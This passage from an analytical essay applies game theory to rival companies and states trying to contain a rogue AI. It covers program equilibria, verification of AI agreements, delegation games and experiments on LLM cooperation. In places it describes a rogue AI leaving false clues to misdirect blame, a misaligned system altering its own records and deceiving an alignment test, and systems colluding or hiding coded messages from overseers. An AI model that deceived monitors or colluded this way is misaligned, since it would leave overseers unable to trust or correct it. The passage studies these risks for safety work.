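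In this case, mild rivalry changes nothing. That fits Snidal's finding that concern for relative gains matters much less when the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. But if helping lowered a defender's payoff by 5.9 instead of 3, very slight rivalry would stop a defender from joining a rival who helps.

A larger threat can offset stronger rivalry. At $k = 0.6$, a defender will give up at most 2.4 to help a rival who is helping, so it refuses to give up 3. If the defenders come to believe that each of them would lose 40 to the rogue instead of 20, this limit doubles to 4.8 and the defender helps. At $k = 0.9$, they would have to believe that each would lose at least 100.

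The view that a common danger unites rivals can therefore be right when $L$ is large, and the view that rivalry divides them can be right when $k$ is close to 1. Grieco's formula fits the same scheme, because $k$ here equals his sensitivity divided by one plus that sensitivity. For example, a sensitivity of 1 gives a $k$ of 0.5. However sensitive the state is, $k$ stays below 1, so a large enough shared loss always leads to cooperation in this game.

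That conclusion depends on the two defenders having equal losses. Suppose one defender would lose 20 to the rogue and its rival would lose 40. With $k$ at 0.5, the first defender's benefit from its own safety exactly cancels its regret at making the rival safer, so it will contribute nothing. The same is true if both losses double. A rogue that threatens everyone, but some much more than others, could therefore meet no resistance from the less exposed defenders.

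The model also assumes that the defenders agree about the danger. If one believes the loss would be 20 and the other believes it would be 5, the second will not give up 3 to help contain the rogue AI, even without any rivalry. The first will still act alone, with a 0.6 chance of containment, and the second will benefit without contributing.

The probabilities would be different for a weakest-link task. Suppose two defenders acting together contain the rogue with probability 0.9, but one acting alone does so with probability only 0.3, because the rogue moves to the other's machines. If helping costs 3 and there is no rivalry, each wants to help only if the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. They argue that a race to superintelligence is one, because states that understand the danger prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. They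 propose ways to verify that each side keeps to an agreement. Similarly, evidence that a rival has begun closing the rogue's accounts could be enough to persuade a hesitant defender to join the response.

Repetition can also support cooperation, because a defender that shirks now may be refused help later. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with AI assistance, lists the standard conditions: the players must be patient, the game must go on indefinitely, and each player must be able to see what the others did. Small incidents might recur often enough to build a habit of cooperation. But a rogue AI that destroyed the defenders would leave no later round in which to punish shirking.

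The number of defenders matters as well. Lieshout argues that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for members to notice when someone fails to contribute. A dozen leading developers might manage this, but the thousands of companies that rent out servers probably could not.

### Blaming the wrong party

A government might mistake the rogue's attack for its rival's, although the discussion so far has assumed that both defenders know they face a rogue. In Kreps and Brundage's collection, Karl Mueller points out that a large missile strike would be obvious, whereas cyberattacks and sabotage could remain covert. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the risk of miscalculation is greatest while states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and intentions.

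Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which rivals already expect sabotage from each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might limit such an attack, for instance by using cyber weapons, in the hope of avoiding a wider war. If a rogue AI then disabled an American data centre, officials would mistake this for the attack they had been expecting from China. The rogue AI would not need to frame anyone, although it could easily gain time by leaving Chinese-language notes in its code.

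A Chinese denial would hardly help, since China would deny the attack whether or not it was guilty. If American officials thought there was a 20% chance that a rogue was responsible and an 80% chance that China was, they should think the same after the denial. Even if China were willing to help against a rogue, the United States would value its own contribution at only a fifth of what it would be worth if a rogue were certainly responsible. In the worked example without rivalry, the highest cost it would accept falls from 6 to 1.2, so it would refuse to help at a cost of 3.

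Evidence that a guilty government would rarely provide can change this. Suppose China would open the suspected servers to American inspectors half the time if it were innocent, but only 5% of the time if it were guilty. If China opens them, the probability that a rogue was responsible rises from 20% to about 71%. The United States would then give up as much as about 4.3 and would join the response. If China refuses, the probability falls only to about 12%, because even an innocent government often has secrets on its servers. A hotline between the two governments would let China offer inspection sooner, but would do little to make a denial without evidence more convincing.

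A state can cause the opposite mistake by attacking its rival and blaming a rogue AI. Chinese intelligence officers caught stealing an American model's weights could say that one of China's own systems had escaped and acted without orders. Similarly, a developer whose agents broke into a competitor's servers might call the break-in a malfunction, and outsiders would struggle to show that an employee had ordered it.

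Governments could remove this excuse by holding every owner fully responsible for what its AI systems do, whether or not the owner ordered it. But then a company or state that had really lost control of a system would have a strong reason to hide the escape, and its rivals would lose the early warning they need most. A lighter penalty for owners who report an escape immediately would preserve some of that warning, but it would also give a spy agency a reason to prepare a false report before its operation begins.

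Misattribution does the most damage when the victim retaliates. If Washington blamed China for the rogue's attack and disabled Chinese servers, it might destroy records showing who was responsible, or machines that China was using to look for the rogue. China would also have suffered a real American attack, and its officials could reasonably refuse to share anything with the Americans, even after both governments knew that a rogue had started it.

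## The view that AI systems can cooperate where their principals cannot

If the United States retaliates against China for a rogue AI's attack, both governments end up worse off than if they had shared their evidence and hunted the rogue AI together. Some people hope that AI systems could reach and keep such a deal where human officials would fail. Knowing why officials fail helps in judging that hope.

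### Why rational rivals fail to agree

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, given that war is destructive. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 10. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives the first between 50 and 70. Fearon argued that a good explanation of war must show why the two sides could not reach such a split, which a list of their reasons for hostility doesn't do.

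He found two explanations convincing. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He found a third explanation, that some stakes are indivisible, less convincing because states can usually compensate the loser or take turns. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem too. For example, two companies that both insist on leading the response to a rogue AI could draw lots if the loser would respect the result.

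The same puzzle arises among defenders. In the worked example, neither defender helped when helping cost each of them 10, although both would have gained from an agreement to help.

### Checking secrets without revealing them

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even. Japan had learned a lot from its spies about Russian weaknesses in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. If Russia had known all this, it might have compromised. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and as Fearon points out, Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

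An AI inspector might have got around this. Both sides would load the same system onto an isolated computer, let it read the war plans and output one number, and then erase it so that, unlike a human inspector, it would not remember the plans. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a similar arrangement in which an AI system trusted by both countries would test a country's models and reveal only the result. They think this arrangement would be very useful but depends on favourable progress in AI.

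In a rogue AI crisis, such an inspector could search Chinese servers for traces of the escape without showing American officials anything else. In the earlier example, an innocent China opened its servers to American inspectors only half the time. If an AI inspector raised that to 90%, while a guilty China still agreed only 5% of the time, China's agreement would raise the probability that a rogue was responsible from 20% to about 82%, instead of 71%. A refusal would also be more informative, lowering the probability to under 3%.

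However, the inspector can read only the files its host provides. If a guilty China could forge its server logs well enough to risk an inspection 30% of the time, China's agreement to one would raise the probability to only 43%, which is too low for the United States to help at a cost of 3. Each government would also have to verify that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

AI systems could negotiate much faster than diplomats, but speed would not necessarily make their messages more believable. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to give such warnings whether or not it meant to fight, and they could have discounted many more for the same reason.

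Speed is more useful when the defenders already want to cooperate and only need to settle who does what. In the worked example, at a helping cost of 7, each defender would act if it knew the other would not. A quick message could stop both from waiting while the rogue spreads.

### Promises that one side would like to break

Even rivals with no secrets from each other may fail to agree. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not deter this, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

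When attacking first is a large enough advantage, no peaceful settlement can satisfy both states. Suppose whichever state attacks first would win with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each state 15% of the value of whatever they dispute. Each state would then need at least 55% of it to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them that much. If two governments gave each other access to their networks to hunt a rogue AI, each could be similarly tempted to use that access to attack the other first.

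A rising state also cannot credibly promise to demand no more once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight early. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this argument to conflict between humans and AI systems, whose abilities could grow in sudden jumps. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies it to the race between states and treats commitment problems as a greater danger than private information. Allies against a rogue AI would face the same problem. One of them could promise to share any data centres it captured from the rogue, but once it had captured them it would be the stronger partner and could refuse.

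Rivals can check whether a computer program will keep an agreement by reading its code, at least if the program is simple, but they have no comparable way to check whether a president will keep his word.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program to make its choice. A program is stored as text, so another program can read it and compare it with its own text.

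Suppose companies A and B each submit a program that decides, once, whether to help against a rogue AI. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where helping costs 10, each company expects to lose 12 if both help, 16 if neither does, 8 if only its rival helps, and 18 if it helps alone. If the programs could only make a fixed choice, both companies would submit one that refuses. But both could instead submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, help. Otherwise, do not help."

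1. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and helps. Each company expects to lose 12.
2. If B submits a program that never helps, the texts differ, so A's program refuses as well. B now expects to lose 16.
3. If B submits a program that always helps, the texts still differ and A's program still refuses. B expects to lose 18.

Neither A nor B can therefore gain by switching to another program. This is a program equilibrium, a stable outcome among programs that can read each other's code and base their choices on it. The companies do not need a court, a second round or goodwill to reach it.

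Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it could make itself if all the others were trying to hurt it. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. For example, A's program could always help while B's helped only a third of the time. A would then expect to lose 16, the same as if neither had helped, and B only about 9.3. So the companies would still have to bargain over which programs to submit, and Tennenholtz's theorem does not specify how.

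The exact-copy program is also fragile. If an engineer at one company adds a stray space, the two programs no longer cooperate, and the chance of containing the rogue falls from 90% to 20%. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls such a program CliqueBot and compares a world full of them to all-out war between incompatible cliques. A company could give its program a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to choose those texts in advance.

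Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does, and write $\Box A$ for "there is a proof of $A$". By the way the programs work,

$$\Box A \to B \quad \text{and} \quad \Box B \to A$$

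A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof about each of them. If such a proof existed, both programs would therefore cooperate:

$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$$

By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The system can prove the line above, so it can also prove $A \land B$. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

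FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logic never proves anything false. Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages, so FairBot avoids CliqueBot's main weakness.

Barasz and colleagues were unhappy that FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could do better by defecting. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Among defenders, PrudentBot would therefore free-ride on generous allies. If B had unconditionally promised to help A, a PrudentBot acting for A would leave B to fight the rogue alone. A's expected loss would fall from 12 to 8, but the chance of containing the rogue would fall from 90% to 60%.

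A simpler approach is for each program to simulate the other and copy its action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that, in a small share of cases, each should cooperate without simulating the other. The chain of simulations then ends with a program that cooperates, and all the others copy it. If the share is 5%, the chain averages about 20 links. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) extends this approach to many more games, but shows that it cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

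This kind of cooperation is easier with two players. Barasz and colleagues note that it is harder to imagine three programs agreeing on how to divide a prize when they get nothing unless a majority accepts the split. They also stress that their set-up assumes perfectly reliable exchange of source code and computations that may be impractically long, and they doubt that the results apply straightforwardly to governments or corporations.

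### From short programs to neural networks

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on far too many weights for anyone to read like a short program. Someone with the weights file can copy it exactly but can't reliably tell from it whether the system intends to keep a promise.

Two companies using the same open-weight model could still partly apply the exact-copy test by confirming that their weights match. But a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, and one company's copy might be told to put that company's customers first. The companies would also have to compare instructions, and rivals would rarely want to give their systems identical ones.

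FairBot is harder to imitate, because nobody knows how to prove that a large network will help an ally in every situation. The nearest substitute is to test the rival's model in mock emergencies, but a model that recognised the test could behave well in it and differently in a real emergency. The rival would also have to allow access to its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by AI Futures Project, the US government orders two companies' AI systems to test each other's alignment. The aligned system becomes increasingly sure that the other is misaligned. But the misaligned system has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to its examiner's most suspicious behaviour, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The scenario is not evidence, but I think it identifies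 a real difficulty. If two systems accuse each other, people who cannot follow the technical argument may believe whichever system argues better.

Even thorough inspectors may examine the wrong model, because a government could submit a cooperative system for testing and deploy a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a protected area of the chip, which could show that the deployed weights and code match the tested ones without revealing either. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

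The principal can also retrain its system after the inspection or change the system's instructions. Players in Tennenholtz's game cannot do this, because the computer runs the programs they submitted. A state could imitate that rule by keeping its model in a data centre that its rival also monitors. It could also train the model to refuse to violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of substantial work, but perhaps extremely hard for more capable ones.

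A system trained this way would no longer be fully intent-aligned, since it would disobey its principal whenever the principal wanted to break the agreement. A government would have to build a system that could refuse its orders during a national emergency. I doubt many would do so willingly, though they might accept a narrow version, such as a system that always passes on warnings about a rogue AI.

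### Verifying agreements about AI

Governments can check some facts about AI without knowing any system's intentions. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could verify where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether test results come from the right model.

If governments allowed it, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. New chips could also transmit their locations, which distant servers would check by timing the chips' replies. However, a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. To prevent large training runs, inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links and an outside connection fast enough to answer users in text but too slow to train a model jointly with other groups.

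A more ambitious proposal puts a secure processor beside each chip to check what the chip is doing, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they discuss need years of research.

Such measures could also hinder a rogue AI that tried to train a more capable successor in captured data centres. But there would be no time to install them if the rogue AI spread within days, so the rivals would need to agree on them before a rogue AI appeared.

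Verification is also difficult when the same activity can be harmless or dangerous. Scher (2025) acknowledges this problem in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which proposes an international body to monitor AI development. During a joint response, for instance, a large training run could be producing a tool to find the rogue AI or a weapon to use against an ally afterwards.

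Political leaders may reject a method that their engineers trust. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the United States and China meet this problem in December 2027, when they consider four ways to verify a slowdown. They could rely on their spies, switch off their AI chips under inspection, build monitoring devices into the hardware, or question officials with AI-powered lie detectors. Their engineers expect the hardware devices to work, but neither government is convinced and neither wants to appear to give in, so they make no deal.

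Kokotajlo's team was more hopeful in 2026. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries in the team's new scenario agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, which delays superintelligence until 2040. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Consensus-1

Later in AI 2027, the two countries' AI systems negotiate the treaty that the diplomats could not. They jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty above all else, including any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Consensus-1 is the outside enforcer missing from Fearon's gunslinger example. Neither country has to rely on the other's promise, because neither can later order Consensus-1 to let it cheat.

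But one of the two negotiating systems, China's, is misaligned, because Chinese leaders were afraid of falling behind and gave in to wishful thinking about a quick alignment method. China therefore has no negotiator that reliably represents it. Its system could trade away something China values for something the system itself wants, and Chinese officials would depend on that same system to explain the treaty to them.

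The United States has some protection because its aligned system could look for hidden goals in Consensus-1. If both negotiators were misaligned, they could build an enforcer that served neither country. People could not easily correct it afterwards because it would resist retraining, which is what makes it credible.

Better ways of making binding promises could also help a rogue AI and its accomplices. In AI Futures Project's scenario, a misaligned American system lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, then merges with a misaligned Chinese system so that neither can betray the other.

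Suppose a coalition of five AI systems cannot check its members, and each has an independent 10% chance of being secretly misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is about 41%, and one is enough to leak every shared plan to the rogue. The risk is lower for drastic steps that require a vote. If shutting down a country's data centres needs three of the five votes, the chance that misaligned members could order it by themselves is below 1%. But the failures may not be independent, since developers use similar training methods. In the story AI 2027, the Chinese developer suspects that its system has the same kind of misalignment as the one that OpenBrain, the leading US company, had to abandon.

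Such a coalition should therefore share its plans sparingly and cooperate mostly on work that members can check for themselves. A company can test a rival's software repair before installing it. If the repair comes with a mathematical proof that it closes the flaw, an ordinary computer can confirm that the proof is valid, even if a misaligned system wrote it. The company would still have to look for new flaws in the repair. It would find it much harder to confirm that the rival had deleted every copy of the rogue AI from its own data centres, because most of the evidence would be in the rival's records.

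## The view that AI systems inherit their principals' mistrust

An AI system working for the rival could read those records and report what they show, but if it is intent-aligned, it will do so only if the rival wants it to. A system that faithfully serves a distrustful principal withholds whatever that principal would withhold. On this view, a system's ability to negotiate quickly or prove its honesty helps little, because the principal decides whether the system may use it.

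Some writers on alignment think obedient systems will make the problem worse. They expect the owners of such systems to resist rules about what the systems must do for everybody else, because accepting those rules means giving up power.

### Forbidden, unauthorised or too late

Suppose company A's system finds signs that a rogue AI has copied itself from A's servers to company B's. Whether B hears about it depends on what A's managers have told the system.

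The managers may have forbidden all contact with competitors, in which case the system stays silent. It can still tell them that the ban is a mistake, because a rogue that grows on B's servers will come back stronger. This argument could work if the managers had overestimated what B would learn from a warning, but it would fail if A really gained from B's trouble. Nervous managers might also suspect that something was wrong with a system so eager to help a competitor.

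More often, perhaps, the managers will never have considered the question, and the system has to guess. If they would have approved of the warning, sending it gains $G$ for the company. If they would have objected, it loses $L$. The system should send the warning without asking only if its probability $p$ that they would approve satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If $G$ were 10 and $L$ were 30, for example, it would have to be more than 75% sure. A cannot take back a secret once B knows it, so $L$ may be large, and a careful system will usually treat silence as a refusal.

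In other cases the managers would approve immediately, but the system cannot reach them in time. If getting approval takes six hours and the rogue doubles the number of machines it controls every hour, it will have 64 times as many by the time B gets the warning. A joint operation takes even longer, because both companies have to agree. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that serve different principals, points out that no single principal has authority over all the agents. Disputes must therefore be settled by mutual agreement, by a policy chosen in advance, or through an arbiter that all sides accept.

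Managers can avoid the delay by approving a few narrow actions beforehand, such as sending B the addresses of infected servers. At the same time, they can tell the system what they want in situations they had not considered before. Neither step helps when the managers have thought about cooperation and rejected it.

AI systems do not automatically pick up a principal's mistrust. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) notes that developers have mostly trained and tested agents to help the person they are talking to. Companies now also use agents to deal with other people on a customer's behalf, as Google does with a service that phones small businesses to ask about prices. Such an agent may have to protect its principal from the person it is talking to, and researchers have rarely measured how well agents do this. Better training for this would make agents safer to use in negotiations, but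 it would probably also make them more guarded with allies.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model mathematically how obedient systems can fail their principals. In a delegation game, each of several principals delegates decisions to its own agent, and the agents' combined choices determine what every principal gets. They distinguish problems of control, where an agent does not do what its own principal wants, from problems of cooperation, where the agents work badly together.

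In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car scores 6 if it is alone on the motorway and 2 if it is alone on the beach road. If both take the same road, each scores 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If they had taken different roads, they would have averaged 4.

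Either kind of problem can come from poor alignment or poor capability, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after putting both on a common scale. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is the share of what an agent could achieve, given what the others do, that it actually achieves.
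- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the best total result for all of them.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst stable outcome of acting separately towards the best total result available.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. It is simplest when every agent is individually capable and the agents weigh the principals' interests in the right proportions:

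$$\hat{w}_* - \hat{w} \leq \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i(1 - IA^i) + r(1 - CC)(w_* - w_0)$$

The left side is the gap between the best average result the $n$ principals could have had and the average result they get. In the first term on the right, $IA^i$ is agent $i$'s individual alignment, $\hat{m}^i$ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. In the second term, $CC$ is the agents' collective capability, $w_*$ and $w_0$ are their best average result and their worst stable one, and $r$ converts the agents' units into the principals'. Perfect alignment between each agent and its principal removes the first term but does not change the second.

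An example with invented numbers shows how large the remaining loss can be. Companies A and B each hold records that would help the other clear a rogue AI from its servers. Each company gains 100 from receiving the other's records and loses 1 in secrecy from handing over its own. In this simplified example, neither company gains from the other's recovery.

1. If both systems share, each company gets 99.
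2. If neither shares, each gets 0.
3. If only one shares, its company gets −1 and the other gets 100.

Sharing lowers a company's score by 1 whatever the other company does, so a system that cares only about its own company's result withholds the records. Both systems obey perfectly and reason correctly, but both companies get 0. On the scale that Sourbut and colleagues use, which runs from −1 to 100 here, the companies lose 99 of a possible 101 points, or 98%. They would lose a larger share if secrecy mattered even less. Sourbut and colleagues prove in general that two perfectly controlled agents can waste a share arbitrarily close to 100%.

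In this case, systems that can make a binding exchange, such as the programs that read each other's code, would have a collective capability of 1 and would get 99 for each company. But if A forbids its system from contacting B's, collective capability falls back to 0, even though each system is as aligned with its company as before.

A common enemy does not guarantee a good result. Sourbut and colleagues construct games with many possible actions in which the agents want almost the same things, yet the only stable outcome wastes nearly everything they could have gained. Fear of a rogue AI may bring the principals' interests together without giving their systems a way to act on those shared interests.

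Agents that cooperate perfectly can also weigh their principals' interests wrongly. Suppose two systems can jointly save only one of two data centres, worth 10 to A and 40 to B. If each system rates its own company's data centre at 1, they have no reason to prefer saving B's and might toss a coin. Perfect alignment and capability guarantee only that nobody could make one company better off without hurting the other. Saving either data centre meets that condition, even though saving A's preserves 10 instead of 40.

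Sourbut and colleagues tested their theory on random games. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each for every value. The principals' average result improved as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's bounds were looser there. These tests support the mathematics, but they involved no AI systems.

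They also tried to estimate the four measures from limited observations, and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. Their method for estimating capability requires observations of the agents acting both separately and together. Rivals who had never let their systems work together would therefore have little idea how well the systems could cooperate in an emergency.

In the model, principals are assumed to leave all actions to their AI systems. In a real crisis they would interfere, and much of the case for inherited mistrust is about what they would do.

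### Defenders without permission

A principal that does not trust its own system may refuse to let it act. Byrnes gives this as one of several reasons why good AI systems could fail to stop bad ones. Other reasons are that attacking may be easier than defending, that the defenders may be short of resources, and that somebody has to stop people from building dangerous systems. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

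He is left with three drastic remedies. Governments could forcibly stop everyone from building very capable AI. They could build an enormous defence system, perhaps after an AI had already caused a catastrophe. Or people could rely on friendly systems that they cannot correct or switch off. He thinks all three are unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AI aggressively and partly because a small mistake in carrying them out could be disastrous.

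A defensive AI that nobody can switch off could warn a rival or hunt the rogue AI on someone else's machines without permission. But governments reluctant to build a system that refuses to break a treaty are even less likely to accept one they can never overrule.

Byrnes's point about trust is strongest just after people discover a rogue AI. If the rogue began as a copy of company A's model, A's managers have to ask whether their remaining systems share the same flaw. Switching them all off would be a reasonable precaution, and customers and regulators would probably demand it. A well-aligned system could then be out of action just when it would be most useful.

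One reasonable reply is that a principal could still trust an AI system to isolate the principal's own infected machines or publish a software fix. People already let antivirus programs delete files and banks' computers block suspicious payments without asking each time, because these actions are narrow and usually reversible. The reply is much weaker for actions on other people's computers, where one error could cut off a hospital.

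### Cooperation that looks like collusion

Even principals who want a joint response may close the channel their systems would use to arrange it, because such planning is hard to distinguish from collusion, which is cooperation among AI systems against their principals' wishes. An engineer monitoring the network would see much the same thing whether two companies' systems were planning to trap a rogue AI or to escape. In either case, the systems would exchange long, technical messages at great speed and could offer an innocent explanation.

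The engineer's caution is easy to justify. Suppose that letting an unexplained exchange continue gains the company 5 if it is innocent and loses 1,000 if it is collusion. The company should then block it if the probability of collusion is above about 0.5%. In a known emergency, an innocent exchange might be worth 200, and the company should tolerate a risk of up to about 17%. But if the company blocks the messages, it may not learn that there is an emergency.

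After the break-ins of 2026, engineers have more reason to block communication between the systems by default. They could instead require the systems to write to each other in plain language and keep a record for people to read. This would help if the systems did not hide coded messages in ordinary sentences, and if both companies were willing to let a competitor keep a permanent record of what they disclosed.

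Principals have more reason to worry if collusion comes naturally to capable AI systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can readily prevent it. He says that collusion is less likely to succeed when the systems differ more in abilities, knowledge and situation, and when their roles set them against each other, like auditors and the firms they audit. Adding more systems can make it harder still. People could therefore use very capable systems for safety work without trusting any one of them.

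Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, replied that it was arrogant to assume that people could make 20 much cleverer systems betray each other if the systems would all do better by cooperating. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about clever entities. He also objected to picturing every highly capable system as a mind with its own plans, since much useful work needs only systems that perform limited tasks extremely well.

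Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He granted that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to save the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to plan, design defences, and rehearse attacks, so that the defenders would hold most of the resources when stronger systems arrived. LeCun had a similar hope for the incumbents.

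One reader who found Drexler convincing thought that preventing collusion required careful design and a large group of systems. He expected two unconstrained systems to become almost certain to collude as they grew more capable. A response led by one American and one Chinese system would be much closer to the two-system case.

Yudkowsky thought it safer to build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if the system starts thinking about minds. He disliked having systems spy on each other, because such systems must constantly think about deception. Defenders against a rogue AI could not follow this advice, since finding the rogue means working out what another AI is trying to hide.

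Rival companies' systems already meet many of the conditions that Drexler thinks make collusion harder. Different people built them, they have different confidential information, and their principals want to beat each other. If Drexler is right, those principals can worry less about collusion, but they should not expect their systems to start working together unprompted in a crisis. If Yudkowsky is right, very capable systems could cooperate easily, and their principals would have a strong reason to keep them apart.

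### Experiments with language-model agents

Current language models are often more cooperative than this view suggests. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and described a game in which both sides could gain. The result depended on the prompt and the model.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports 3,950 games about a shared catastrophe. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and can see what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with a probability that the players know in advance. An equal share of the target is 20 units each. Reaching the target is worthwhile for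 the group only if the risk is at least 50%.

Groups made up of one model mostly ignored the size of the risk. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four also contributed when the risk was zero, so every contribution was wasted. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

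The researchers then told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered, as a selfish principal might. The table gives the average contribution per player.

| Model | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
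| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At 90% risk, four of the five models still contributed at least an equal share under the selfish instruction. This is mildly encouraging for a joint defence, because it suggests that a selfish principal's system may contribute when the danger is great. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. The Claude and Gemini models contributed as much at 10% as at 90%, so they may have been contributing by default rather than in response to the risk.

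Asking a model what it thinks would not reveal this. When asked separately, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models mostly identified the strategy with the higher average payoff and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. A company that interviewed its rival's system before relying on it could be badly misled.

Mixed groups were less reliable. Six Gemini players never missed the target, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. When one more round of equal contributions would reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases. Groups of Claude or Grok players could still reach the target with a Qwen player because they contributed more than they needed to. Contributing extra also encouraged free-riding, and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok players. Defenders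 planning a joint response would do well to commit more than the minimum and to expect some allies to contribute less as a result.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closer to testing what principals pass on to their systems. They told three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The models wrote 9,216 strategies in ordinary language and then turned them into code. The strategies played three games in groups of up to 256, without communicating or knowing who the other players were.

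In one of these games, a disaster occurs unless at least half the group contributes. Free-riders receive 1 more than contributors whether the disaster is averted (3 versus 2) or not (1 versus 0). Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copied the models and instructions of more successful users. Across the games, larger groups ended up dominated by selfish instructions and did poorly. This suggests that even people who begin with cooperative systems may make them selfish after seeing a competitor do better.

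Bargaining gives a more hopeful comparison with people. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which players race to achieve secret objectives and can make private deals that nobody enforces. Humans were significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents. They also bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the agents. But when the researchers used this comparison to write new prompts, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. A principal who wants to win can therefore use a few sentences of prompting to change how its agent bargains. Enforceable deals might protect against this, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a bargaining test in which self-interested agents write their own contracts.

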